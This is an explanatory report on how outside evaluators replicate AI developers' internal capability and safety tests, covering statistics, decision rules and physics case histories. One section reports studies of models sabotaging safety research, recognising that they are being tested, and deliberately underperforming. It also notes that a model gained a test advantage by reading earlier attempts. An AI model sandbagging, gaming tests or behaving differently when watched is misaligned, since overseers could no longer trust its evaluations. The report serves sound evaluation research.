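# Independent replication of AI developers' internal capability and safety measurements

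## What a developer's internal measurement is, and what counts as repeating it

An internal measurement is a test of an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that the model's developer either designs or runs and scores itself. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many such tests on each major model before releasing it. They have also published safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or halt. A company relies largely on its own tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and the people who run them work for the company that wants to release the model.

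Replication is the general term for an outside party reproducing a developer's internal result. An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a developer's models or checks its evidence, and that the developer neither employs nor controls. Replication is long established in the sciences but new in AI testing. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for making AI tests valid, transparent and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge".

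### One measurement from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone attack computer networks. Staff write 100 tasks, each requiring the model to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Security specialists call this format capture the flag, and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses it heavily. A harness, which is the software around the model during the test, gives the model each task, carries out its commands, limits its retries and saves a transcript of every step. A grader, here a short script, compares the model's answer with the correct string and records a pass or a fail. The model passes 46 tasks. The company's policy sets the threshold at 50, so managers conclude that the model is below it and release the model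 without further safeguards.

Mistakes can enter at every step. The tasks may lack validity, meaning they don't measure what the developer thinks they measure. For example, a model can be good at hacking puzzles but poor at attacking a real company. The tasks may also have leaked into the training data, so the model can remember answers instead of working them out. Or the instructions may be vague. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, gives an example from the public benchmark Terminal-Bench, where a task could tell the model to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place.

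The harness can lower or raise a score. Too few retries or a missing tool will lower a capable model's score, while leftovers from earlier attempts will raise it. Anthropic saw its own model, Claude, gain an advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of previous attempts. The score also depends on elicitation, the work staff put into prompts, tools and settings to get the model's best performance. Staff who adjust their prompts on the tasks they later report will fit the prompts to those tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies including the UK, the US and the EU, suggests tuning on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the items and reporting only on the rest. Under this rule of thumb, a developer with 100 tasks would base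 the headline score on 20 to 30 of them. The guide also warns that a provider may compress a model to save computing power, or misconfigure the software that runs it, and that the weaker performance is hard to spot in an overall score.

Grading faults can have very large effects on scores. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of published papers. A researcher at the company then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After the fixes and a move to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95 per cent. Because both changes were made together, it is not possible to tell from the two scores how much of the gap came from grading. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a different fault in its own benchmark. The instructions for some tasks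 were to reach a stated score, but the grader gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

Scores can differ by chance even when nothing is broken, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model in the example always solves 31 of the tasks, never solves 39, and solves each of the remaining 30 half the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 31 + 15 = 46, but about one run in ten will score 50 or more, which would have led the company to make the opposite decision.

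The decision also depends on the threshold. Someone chose 50 based on an argument that a model passing fewer than 50 such tasks cannot do serious harm. If that argument is wrong, an accurate score of 46 does not show that the model is safe.

### Re-analysis, re-run and independent measurement

An outside evaluator can check the 46 in several ways. One is re-analysis, which means recomputing the result from the developer's own data without running the model. How much this can check depends on what data the developer shares. An evaluator who has full transcripts can regrade all 100 attempts and look for signs of cheating, while one who has only a list of passes and fails can check little more than the addition.

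A re-run repeats the developer's test on the same model with the same tasks and scoring. It produces new attempts, so it can expose a lucky run, a mislabelled model or an unrecorded setting. It also requires good records. The International Network tells evaluators to keep the full logs along with the model version, provider, exact code version, prompt templates and scoring settings, because others may be unable to interpret or reproduce the logs without these details.

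Independent measurement means testing the same claim with different tasks, tools or methods. In the example, the evaluator would write new hacking tasks, or hire people to try real attacks on a test network with the model's help, and see whether the model still looked weak.

Suppose the grader wrongly failed six correct answers because the model had put a full stop after the string, so the true score is 52 rather than 46. An evaluator who re-grades the transcripts will find the six answers and put the model over the threshold. An evaluator who re-runs the test with the developer's grader will probably get something near 46 again. This is a shared error, meaning a fault present in both the original measurement and its replication. An evaluator with fresh tasks might find that the model passes 60 per cent of them. That result would be a warning, but it would not show whether the old grader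 was faulty or the new tasks were easier.

So re-analysis, which needs the fewest resources of these checks, is the best one for this fault. It would be the worst if the developer had run the test five times and handed over only the run with the lowest score, because the transcripts would show no problem, while a re-run would probably score higher. The best checks for other faults are as follows.

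| Fault behind the 46 | Re-analysis | Re-run | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in adding up the passes | Finds it | Gives a different score | May give a different picture, without a cause |
| Grader fails correct answers | Finds it, given transcripts | Misses it if the grader is the same | May give a different picture, without a cause |
| Unlucky run | Misses it if there was only one run | Finds it, given enough runs | May give a different picture, without a cause |
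| Wrong version of the model | Usually misses it | Finds it if the evaluator has the right version | May give a different picture, without a cause |
| Weak elicitation | Transcripts may hold hints | Misses it | Finds it if the evaluator elicits better |
| Tasks unlike real attacks | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the new tasks are more realistic |
| Threshold in the wrong place | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

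The International Network advises outside evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to detect a badly configured model. But it also means that evaluators look harder for faults when their results differ from the developer's than when they agree, so errors shared by both can go unnoticed.

Scientists have no common names for these activities. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results from new data on the same question. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, defines the terms differently. According to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different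 team "reproduces" a result with the original authors' materials and "replicates" it with its own. Re-running an AI test with the developer's materials produces new data, so it is replication under the National Academies' definitions but reproduction under the ACM's. The ACM also called it replication until 2020, when it swapped its two definitions. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted dozens of publications by their usage and found that some used the words interchangeably and others used them in opposite senses. Barba recommended only that writers always define their terms. The words re-analysis, re-run and independent measurement avoid this confusion.

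### Abilities, safeguards and tendencies

The invented example is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Developers try to run such tests on the model at its strongest. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) says the best time to test is after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the company adds guardrails. An outside evaluator who wants to repeat the test needs the version without guardrails, which the public never gets.

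A safeguard test measures how well the guardrails hold when somebody tries to get round them. A successful attack is easy to repeat, because the tester can share the prompts and anyone with the same access can try them. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the tester's skill and patience. Even if a second team also fails, both teams may have missed an approach that works.

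Other tests measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, which researchers usually call its "propensity". *PropensityBench* (2025) shows how a test can separate propensity from ability. An AI agent gets a job and two kinds of tool, one safe and one that the scenario's rules forbid. Either kind would complete the job. The researchers then make the safe tool return errors, add messages that pressure the agent, and observe whether it uses the forbidden tool.

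Tests of tendencies are the hardest to repeat. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. A second AI model plays the user and makes up the tools' output as the conversation unfolds, with no fixed questions. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. Two runs of the same scenario therefore diverge, and anyone repeating the test must decide whether to count behaviour that appears in an abandoned branch of the conversation but not in the last one. An AI grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but people read a portion of them, and every flag they checked was a false alarm. The team had no confirmed case of sabotage to calibrate the grader against, so they found it hard to tune and relied on human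 readers.

The model may also notice that it is in a test. In the same study, two Anthropic models mentioned this possibility in 12.7 to 36.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. A model may also notice without saying so. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. These scores measure whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment, because the model so often mentioned being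 tested that the results were unreliable.

Li and colleagues point out that the distortion can go either way, since a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has detected that nothing in the simulation is real. A model can also distort capability tests by underperforming on purpose. Still, solving a hacking task without cheating proves that a model can do it, whereas good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that the model will behave well elsewhere. More realistic simulations help up to a point. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding jobs through their improved simulator, the best model could pick the simulation out of a pair only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise.

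Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, a tester has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs. Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping detection. In that case, a second team with a similar simulator would also find nothing, and both teams would make the same error.

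### Where replication sits among outside checks

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described how its member firms use outside evaluators, and divided the work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation examines the developer's own assessment. Robustness work tests the same safety claims by other methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biologists who help design a test. This adds to the internal measurement without checking it.

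The Forum classes replication testing, which is the same as a re-run as described above, under confirmation. Evaluators sometimes repeat a whole suite of tests with identical prompts and scoring, but more often they repeat only the few key tests whose results matter most. The Forum reports that this often reveals implementation errors, biased scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. It adds that evaluators may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which are often difficult to get. The Forum places independent measurement under robustness and has no separate heading for re-analysis.

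The other part of confirmation is evidence review, which means judging whether a developer's data and reasoning support its conclusion, with or without new tests. The Forum separates a methodology review, which looks at the design of the tests, from a holistic review, which follows the argument from results to decision. In the invented example, a holistic review is the check most likely to expose a badly chosen threshold. A methodology review could show that the tasks were only puzzles, but the Forum accepts that it cannot catch implementation errors. Reviewers would find the grading rule sensible and miss the full stop that made it fail.

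When outsiders assess a developer's model, they do not always re-run the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of outside assessment: evaluators apply their own methods, outsiders review OpenAI's methodology, and subject experts try the model and score the help it gives. None of these repeats an OpenAI test as OpenAI ran it. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results "rather than repeat similar work", saying that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the retraining procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something broader, an audit in which third parties with secure access to confidential information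 verify a company's safety and security claims and also examine its practices.

There are several types of outside evaluator. Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio develop their own tests. METR tests models on long autonomous tasks, and SecureBio tests their knowledge of virology. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can draw on national security expertise that private groups lack. Specialist firms such as Irregular, which assesses models' hacking abilities, work for developers under contract. Benchmark organisations such as Epoch AI test many companies' models on public sets of tasks and publish the scores side by side.

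## Theory: when a second measurement is worth its cost

A replication costs money and delays a decision, so nobody can replicate every internal measurement. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a simple rule for when a replication is worth doing. Statistics helps estimate how likely a replication is to find an error.

### A rule for replicating first

Suppose a developer's test puts a model below a threshold, and the company must decide whether to act on that result now or replicate it first. Four quantities bear on the choice:

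- p, the chance that the result is wrong in the dangerous direction, meaning that the model is really above the threshold
- d, the chance that a replication would reveal such an error
- L, the loss from acting on the error, for example by releasing the model without safeguards
- C, the cost of replicating, which includes testing, delay and false alarms

If the company acts now, its expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability) is p × L. If it replicates first, it pays C whatever happens, and it suffers L only when the result is wrong and the replication misses the error. The probability of that is p × (1 − d), so the total is C + p × (1 − d) × L. This is less than p × L whenever

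p × d × L > C

If p is 10 per cent, d is 60 per cent, and L and C are 100 and 3 in the same unit, then p × d × L is 6. This is more than C, so the company should replicate. If p is 2 per cent, the product is 1.2 and the company should act on the result it has. The company breaks even when p is 5 per cent.

C includes the cost of false alarms, because a replication can contradict an accurate result and the company may then add safeguards it does not need. If this happens to 5 per cent of accurate results, and needless safeguards cost 20, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. Testing and delay would make up the other 2.1 of C.

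The company's third option is to add the safeguards straight away. If p is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that they are needless, so if they cost 20, the expected cost is 18, compared with 3 + 4 = 7 for replicating. But if the safeguards cost only 5, the expected cost of adding them is 4.5, and the company should add them and skip the replication.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. In the rule above, the signal is the replication, and p × d × L is its value before costs. That value is lower if the company might not act on the result. If the company would release the model whatever the replication found, the replication has no value for that decision. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the company would ignore bad news, the 6 in the example falls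 to 3.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a company's testing of an AI system already in use, arguing that evaluation is valuable only if it leads to a repair that would not otherwise have been made. The company received findings every two weeks but changed the production system only three times. Engineers' time for repairs may have been scarcer than information, or the company may have had a policy of bundling changes together.

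### What shared error does to the calculation

The d of 60 per cent assumes that the replication doesn't have the same fault as the original. If half of all dangerous errors lie in the tasks or the grader, a re-run with the same tasks and grader misses all of these and catches 60 per cent of the others, so d falls to 30 per cent. Then p × d × L is 3, the same as C, and the company gains nothing on average by replicating.

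More re-runs won't help much. If each one has an independent 60 per cent chance of catching the errors that re-runs can detect, a second re-run raises d from 30 to 42 per cent. The extra 12 points are worth 1.2, well below the cost of 3. Even an unlimited number of re-runs would raise d to only 50 per cent.

Lakens's textbook chapter *Replication Studies* distinguishes random errors, which average out over many repetitions, from systematic errors, which don't. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilos won't show that a heavier person has gained weight, however often the person steps on it. A researcher with a different scale would notice the gain. For the same reason, physicists at the particle laboratory CERN repeat some measurements in a second detector with a different design.

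So the company should compare kinds of replication by the difference between p × d × L and C. Suppose, keeping p at 10 per cent and L at 100, that it has these choices:

| Replication | d | C | p × d × L − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis of the developer's transcripts | 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Re-run with the same tasks and grader | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| Independent measurement with new tasks | 70% | 5 | 2 |

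The independent measurement is the best single choice even though it costs the most. If the company could spend no more than 3, it should choose the re-analysis. These figures are invented, and different ones would change the order.

Shared error also makes a replication that agrees with the original result less reassuring. The National Academies point out that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct. Suppose that p, the chance that the original result is wrong, is 10 per cent, and d, the chance that a replication would detect such an error, is 60 per cent. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the result is wrong despite the agreement is 4/94, or about 4 per cent. If shared error lowers d to 30 per cent, the chance is 7/97, or about 7 per cent. A company that overlooks the shared error will think the replication removed more than half of the risk,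 when it removed less than a third.

A high d is not enough if the test also raises many false alarms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security vendor's research lab, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose an attack campaign finds harmful behaviour in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then strong evidence of safety. It is as strong as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark where an unsafe model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. But if the campaign finds harm in 85 per cent of acceptable models instead of 10 per cent, even five campaigns that find nothing are weaker evidence than one was at the lower rate.

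### How far chance can move a score

A replication will rarely give exactly the same score as the original, so anyone comparing the two has to know how large a difference chance can produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics for AI tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. For a score s on n independent tasks, each marked pass or fail, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

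√(s(1 − s)/n)

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If evaluators drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true score.

Suppose the threshold is 25 per cent and the model scores 18 per cent on 100 tasks. The standard error is 3.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 10.5 to 25.5 per cent, so the test can't rule out that the model is at the threshold. A model with a true score of exactly 25 per cent would score 18 or lower about one time in 16. That is still true if, as a developer might argue, only the top of the range matters for safety and a less strict test is fair.

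With 400 tasks and the same score, the standard error halves to 1.9 points, and the interval runs from 14.2 to 21.8 per cent, which excludes the 25 per cent threshold. The number of tasks needed rises steeply as the score approaches the threshold. A developer whose model scores 23 per cent needs about 1,700 tasks to exclude 25 per cent.

Both scores in a comparison contain chance error. Two 100-task runs with scores near 20 per cent each have a standard error of 4 points. If the tasks for each run were drawn separately, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, and the scores must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A developer could report 18 per cent and an outside evaluator 27 per cent without either having made a mistake.

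Safeguard tests often end with no failures, and the formula above is no use when the score is zero. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the upper limit on its true rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, it has a 59 per cent chance of giving none in 520. A second team with 520 new prompts therefore has a d of only 41 per cent, and would need about 3,000 prompts to raise it to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the prompts resemble the ones that matter in real use, which a larger test cannot guarantee.

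### Repeated tasks, related tasks and paired comparisons

Running 100 tasks four times can give less information than running 400 different tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a model always produces the same answer to the same question. The repeats then add no information, but an analyst who uses 400 as the sample size will get a standard error half as large as it should be. Averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this mistake.

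Repeating tasks reduces the error that comes from variation in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. Making four attempts at each task instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Unlimited attempts would cut it by two-thirds, while four times as many tasks with one attempt each would cut it by three-quarters.

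Related tasks cause a similar problem. If a developer writes ten versions of the same break-in, a model that solves one will probably solve most of the others. A common correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within the group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, Kaur gets a divisor of 3.4. The 400 tasks in the example above would be equivalent to about 118 independent tasks, and the top of the interval would go back up from 21.8 to 24.9 per cent.

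This error is common. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical AI testing are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Standard errors that are too small can make a developer overconfident that a model is below a threshold, and can lead an outside evaluator to see a conflict between two scores that differ only by chance.

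Using the same tasks in both measurements can make smaller differences detectable. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one result from the other task by task. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. If each run has a standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4² − 2 × 4 × 4 × r), where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the difference must be about 11 points if r is 0, 8 points if r is 0.5, and 3.5 points if r is 0.9.

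Pairing the two measurements on the same tasks cancels out the tasks' difficulty, which makes a re-run more sensitive to the faults it can catch, such as a wrong model version. But it also cancels out any fault in the tasks themselves. An evaluator who draws new tasks might find such a fault, but the comparison will be less precise.

### Statistical power, and what counts as agreement

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose a faulty grader lowers a model's score by ten points, so the developer reports 18 per cent when the true score is 28, above the threshold of 25. An outside evaluator runs 100 new tasks with a sound grader and checks whether the two scores differ by more than chance would explain. The power of this comparison is only about 40 per cent. If both teams had used 275 tasks instead of 100, it would be 80 per cent.

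The evaluator can't fix this by enlarging the replication alone, because the chance error in the developer's 100 tasks limits power to about 74 per cent however many tasks the evaluator adds. Lakens describes the same problem in psychology, where many original studies were so small that hardly any replication could differ significantly from them.

Comparing the new score with the threshold works better. If the evaluator raises the alarm at any score above 25 per cent on the 100 new tasks, the chance of catching the error rises to about 70 per cent. The chance of a false alarm is about 3 per cent if the developer's 18 per cent is right, but more than a quarter if the model's true score is 23 per cent. Near a threshold, the evaluator has to accept frequent false alarms or use many more tasks.

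Detecting small differences takes many questions or repeated runs. Under conditions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of three points with 80 per cent power takes about 970 questions, even in a paired comparison. For tests of AI agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of 2 per cent takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent at 80 per cent power, and 15 at 95 per cent.

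A non-significant difference between two measurements does not show that they agree. The developer's 18 per cent and the evaluator's 27 per cent, each measured on 100 separate tasks, do not differ significantly, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +20.5 points and so includes zero. Yet the threshold lies between the two scores. If people treated every non-significant difference as confirmation, a developer could get almost any result confirmed by commissioning a small enough replication.

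An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that the scores agree. The two teams first choose the largest difference that would not matter, say five points. They conclude that the scores agree only if the confidence interval for the difference, by convention 90 per cent, lies entirely between −5 and +5. If both teams scored near 20 per cent on separate tasks, each would need about 1,100 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of passing when there is no real difference. If they instead compared results task by task on a shared set, with a correlation of 0.9, about 110 tasks would be enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a procedure that fixes equivalence limits in advance and compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

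*Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) offers a test for a different situation, in which the original study claims to have found an effect and the replication finds little or nothing. The test calculates the effect size that the original study had a 33 per cent chance of detecting. If the replication shows that the true effect is smaller than this, the original study was too small to detect it reliably. In an example from Lakens, the original study has 30 people in each group and reports an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. It had a 33 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. A replication with 100 people in each group finds no effect and rules out anything above 0.28, so it counts as a failure to replicate. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, a replication needs 2.5 times the original sample for this test to have 80 per cent power when the true effect is zero.

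This method would suit a trial in which a developer reports that people do better at a task with a model's help. It suits safety claims less well, which are usually that an ability is absent or small. Lakens also calls the 33 per cent figure arbitrary and would prefer researchers to name the smallest effect that matters. AI developers have an advantage over psychologists here, because a published threshold already gives them a figure to test against.

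### Published criteria for choosing what to replicate

The National Academies listed considerations for funders and researchers deciding where to spend money on replication. Results deserve more attention if they matter for policy or for people's own decisions, if they are surprising or controversial, or if the original study had a weak design or a possible bias, such as one from its source of funding. Funders should also weigh the cost of replication against the value of confirming the result. The list does not include a way to combine these considerations.

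Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, do combine them, in a model for researchers who can replicate only a few of several candidate claims. They define a claim's replication value as its value multiplied by the current uncertainty about it. Uncertainty is 0 when people are sure that the claim is true or sure that it is false, and 1 when they think the two equally likely. On the scale in one of their examples, a claim with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with a 2 per cent chance has an uncertainty of 0.04. If p is the chance of being wrong, uncertainty is 2 × p for any p below 50 per cent. In that range, if value stands for the loss L from being wrong, replication value ranks claims in the same order as p × L.

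The two measures diverge when the result is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. If a company thinks its result is 95 per cent likely to be wrong, p × d × L is very high, but Isager and colleagues' uncertainty is only 0.1. Their measure is the better guide in that case, because the company has little to learn from a replication and should not rely on the result. However, their measure treats errors in both directions alike, while a company deciding about safeguards should worry more about a score that is too low than one that is too high.

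Isager and colleagues also looked at the reasons researchers gave in 68 published replications. Of these, 52 mentioned value and 51 mentioned uncertainty, while only four explicitly mentioned low cost or feasibility.

For AI, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that evaluators usually focus on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. Its example is a model that falls just below a threshold for doing AI research on its own. The table sorts the three sets of criteria by the part of the rule they affect.

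| Source | p | d | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Surprise, controversy, possible bias, weak design | Not on the list | Importance for policy, personal decisions or later research | Cost weighed against value |
| Isager and colleagues | Uncertainty about the claim | Quality of the replication | Value of the claim | Cost and feasibility |
| Frontier Model Forum | Surprise, closeness to a threshold | Access to a near-identical model and full documentation | Importance for safety | Time, computing power, exposure of secrets |

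How close a result is to a threshold strongly affects p. If a company had no earlier view of a model's score, a result of 18 per cent on 100 tasks leaves about a 6 per cent chance that the true score is above a threshold of 25 per cent. A result of 23 per cent leaves about a 35 per cent chance. These figures include only sampling error, not bad graders or weak elicitation. But L may be lower near a threshold, since a model with a true score of 26 per cent is probably not much more dangerous than one with 24. A result far below the threshold could be more worth replicating if the most likely error is a broken harness that makes a very capable model score low.

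The case for repeating a surprising measurement depends on the direction of the surprise. If a new model scores well below its predecessor on a hacking test, the developer should suspect the test. A surprisingly high score will lead the developer to add safeguards anyway, so an error there does less harm. Every internal measurement comes from a company with an interest in the result, so possible bias is a reason to set p higher for all of them, but it doesn't help anyone choose which ones to repeat.

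Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) put more weight on harm in *How can we make sound replication decisions?* They discuss a vaccine that billions of people will receive after promising but small early trials, and argue that large replications are worth the expense if the possible harm is serious enough or common enough. In the rule's terms, a large enough L can justify a replication even when p is low.

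### If p and L are only guesses

The obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows p or L. There is no long record of which AI measurements turned out to be wrong, and estimates of the harm from a misused model differ enormously, so a company could choose values that give the answer it wants.

Isager and colleagues reply that someone choosing among candidates needs to know only their order. If an evaluator has time for two replications and ten results to choose from, it doesn't matter whether p is 5 or 10 per cent for the top candidate, as long as it stays at the top. This is a good answer for dividing up evaluators' scarce time, but only if the replications are about equally good at removing uncertainty. Suppose result A has a p of 20 per cent and result B a p of 5 per cent, with an L of 100 for both. A ranks first on p × L. But if A's likely fault is in tasks that the replication would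 copy, d might be 10 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. Replicating A is then worth 2 and replicating B is worth 4, so the ranking also needs a rough value for d.

Evaluators can measure part of d directly. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the test procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the procedure finds it. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. A control may overstate how well the procedure works, because the model being evaluated might recognise the test and hide its ability when the control model does not.

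Ranking can't settle whether to replicate at all. Isager and colleagues accept that their measure only compares candidates with each other, so even the top candidate might not be worth its cost. To decide, the company can rearrange the rule to find the value of p above which replication is worthwhile, which is C/(d × L). With a C of 3, a d of 60 per cent and an L of 1,000, this threshold is 0.5 per cent. Few people would claim to be more than 99.5 per cent sure that a new kind of internal measurement isn't wrong in the dangerous direction, so the company should replicate even though nobody knows p exactly. With the same C, a d of 30 per cent and an L of 50, the threshold is 20 per cent, and reasonable people could disagree about whether p is that high. Epoch AI's comparison of developers' scores with outside re-runs gives a rough idea of how often the numbers differ, but a difference is not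 always an error.

A regulator can also state how bad it considers each kind of mistake and calculate how much evidence it therefore needs. Kaur considers a regulator that regards an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a needless delay and initially thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5 per cent, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer before approving release. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs about 92,000. The regulator still has to choose the factor of 100 and the starting odds, but others can see and dispute those choices.

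The remaining problem is who supplies the numbers. Isager and colleagues warn that researchers might inflate a study's replication value to win funding. A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive, to report a low p and a high C. An outside evaluator who depends on replication work for income has a reason to report a high p and a low C. Rough values are good enough for many of these decisions, but a party that gains from the result should not choose them alone.

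## Case histories from physics: instruments that misled the groups that built them

Physicists have examined several wrong or disputed measurements closely enough to see which repeat measurements missed a fault because they shared it, and which checks exposed it. In five of the six cases below, a group trusted an instrument it had built and announced a result that later checks contradicted. In the sixth, a new team repeated a measurement of the muon's magnetism and got the same answer.

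These cases can't show how often such measurements fail. People remember them because the claims were dramatic and the failures public, so they leave out sound results that attracted little notice and wrong ones that nobody checked. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes, which large replication projects try to obtain.

### N-rays (1903–04)

In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He said an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he gave the positions of the spectrum's lines to a tenth of a millimetre.

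Blondlot's detector for N-rays was a thin strip of phosphorescent paint, which supposedly glowed a little brighter when the rays hit it. An observer moved the strip across the spectrum in a dark room and judged the brightness by eye. Other scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing N-rays too, while several leading physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing.

In September 1904, about a year and a half after the claim was first made, the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory. During a demonstration he secretly removed the prism from the apparatus, and the observer kept reporting the same line positions. Without a prism there could be no spectrum, so the readings must have come from the observer's expectations. A second observer would not have exposed this, because he would also have known where the lines were supposed to be.

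### Weber's gravitational waves (1969–75)

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His two detectors, one in Maryland and the other about 1,000 kilometres away near Chicago, registered pulses at the same moment more often than seemed likely by chance. He later reported several such coincidences a day.

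Each of Weber's detectors was an aluminium bar weighing more than a tonne, with crystals attached that turned its vibrations into a voltage. He looked for vibrations that appeared in two bars at once, because a gravitational wave would shake both, while a passing lorry might shake only one. To estimate how many of these coincidences were accidental, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again, then treated the excess in the original count as his signal.

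Groups in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Germany and Italy built their own bars and did not find the excess of coincidences that Weber had reported. David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester, found a mistake in Weber's computer program that had created most of the coincidences in one stretch of data. Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between his bar and Douglass's. But the two laboratories had recorded times by different clocks, and critics argued, according to an account in Nautilus, that the matching data came from moments four hours apart. No wave could have caused those coincidences, so Weber's way of selecting events could produce a signal from noise.

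Physicists never traced all of Weber's coincidences to specific faults. Collins (2011), a sociologist who began interviewing the scientists involved in 1972, recalls that by about 1975, six years after the claim, nobody believed Weber had detected gravitational waves. Weber, who died in 2000, never accepted that verdict.

### OPERA's early neutrinos (2011–12)

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The discrepancy was six standard errors (6σ), and physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

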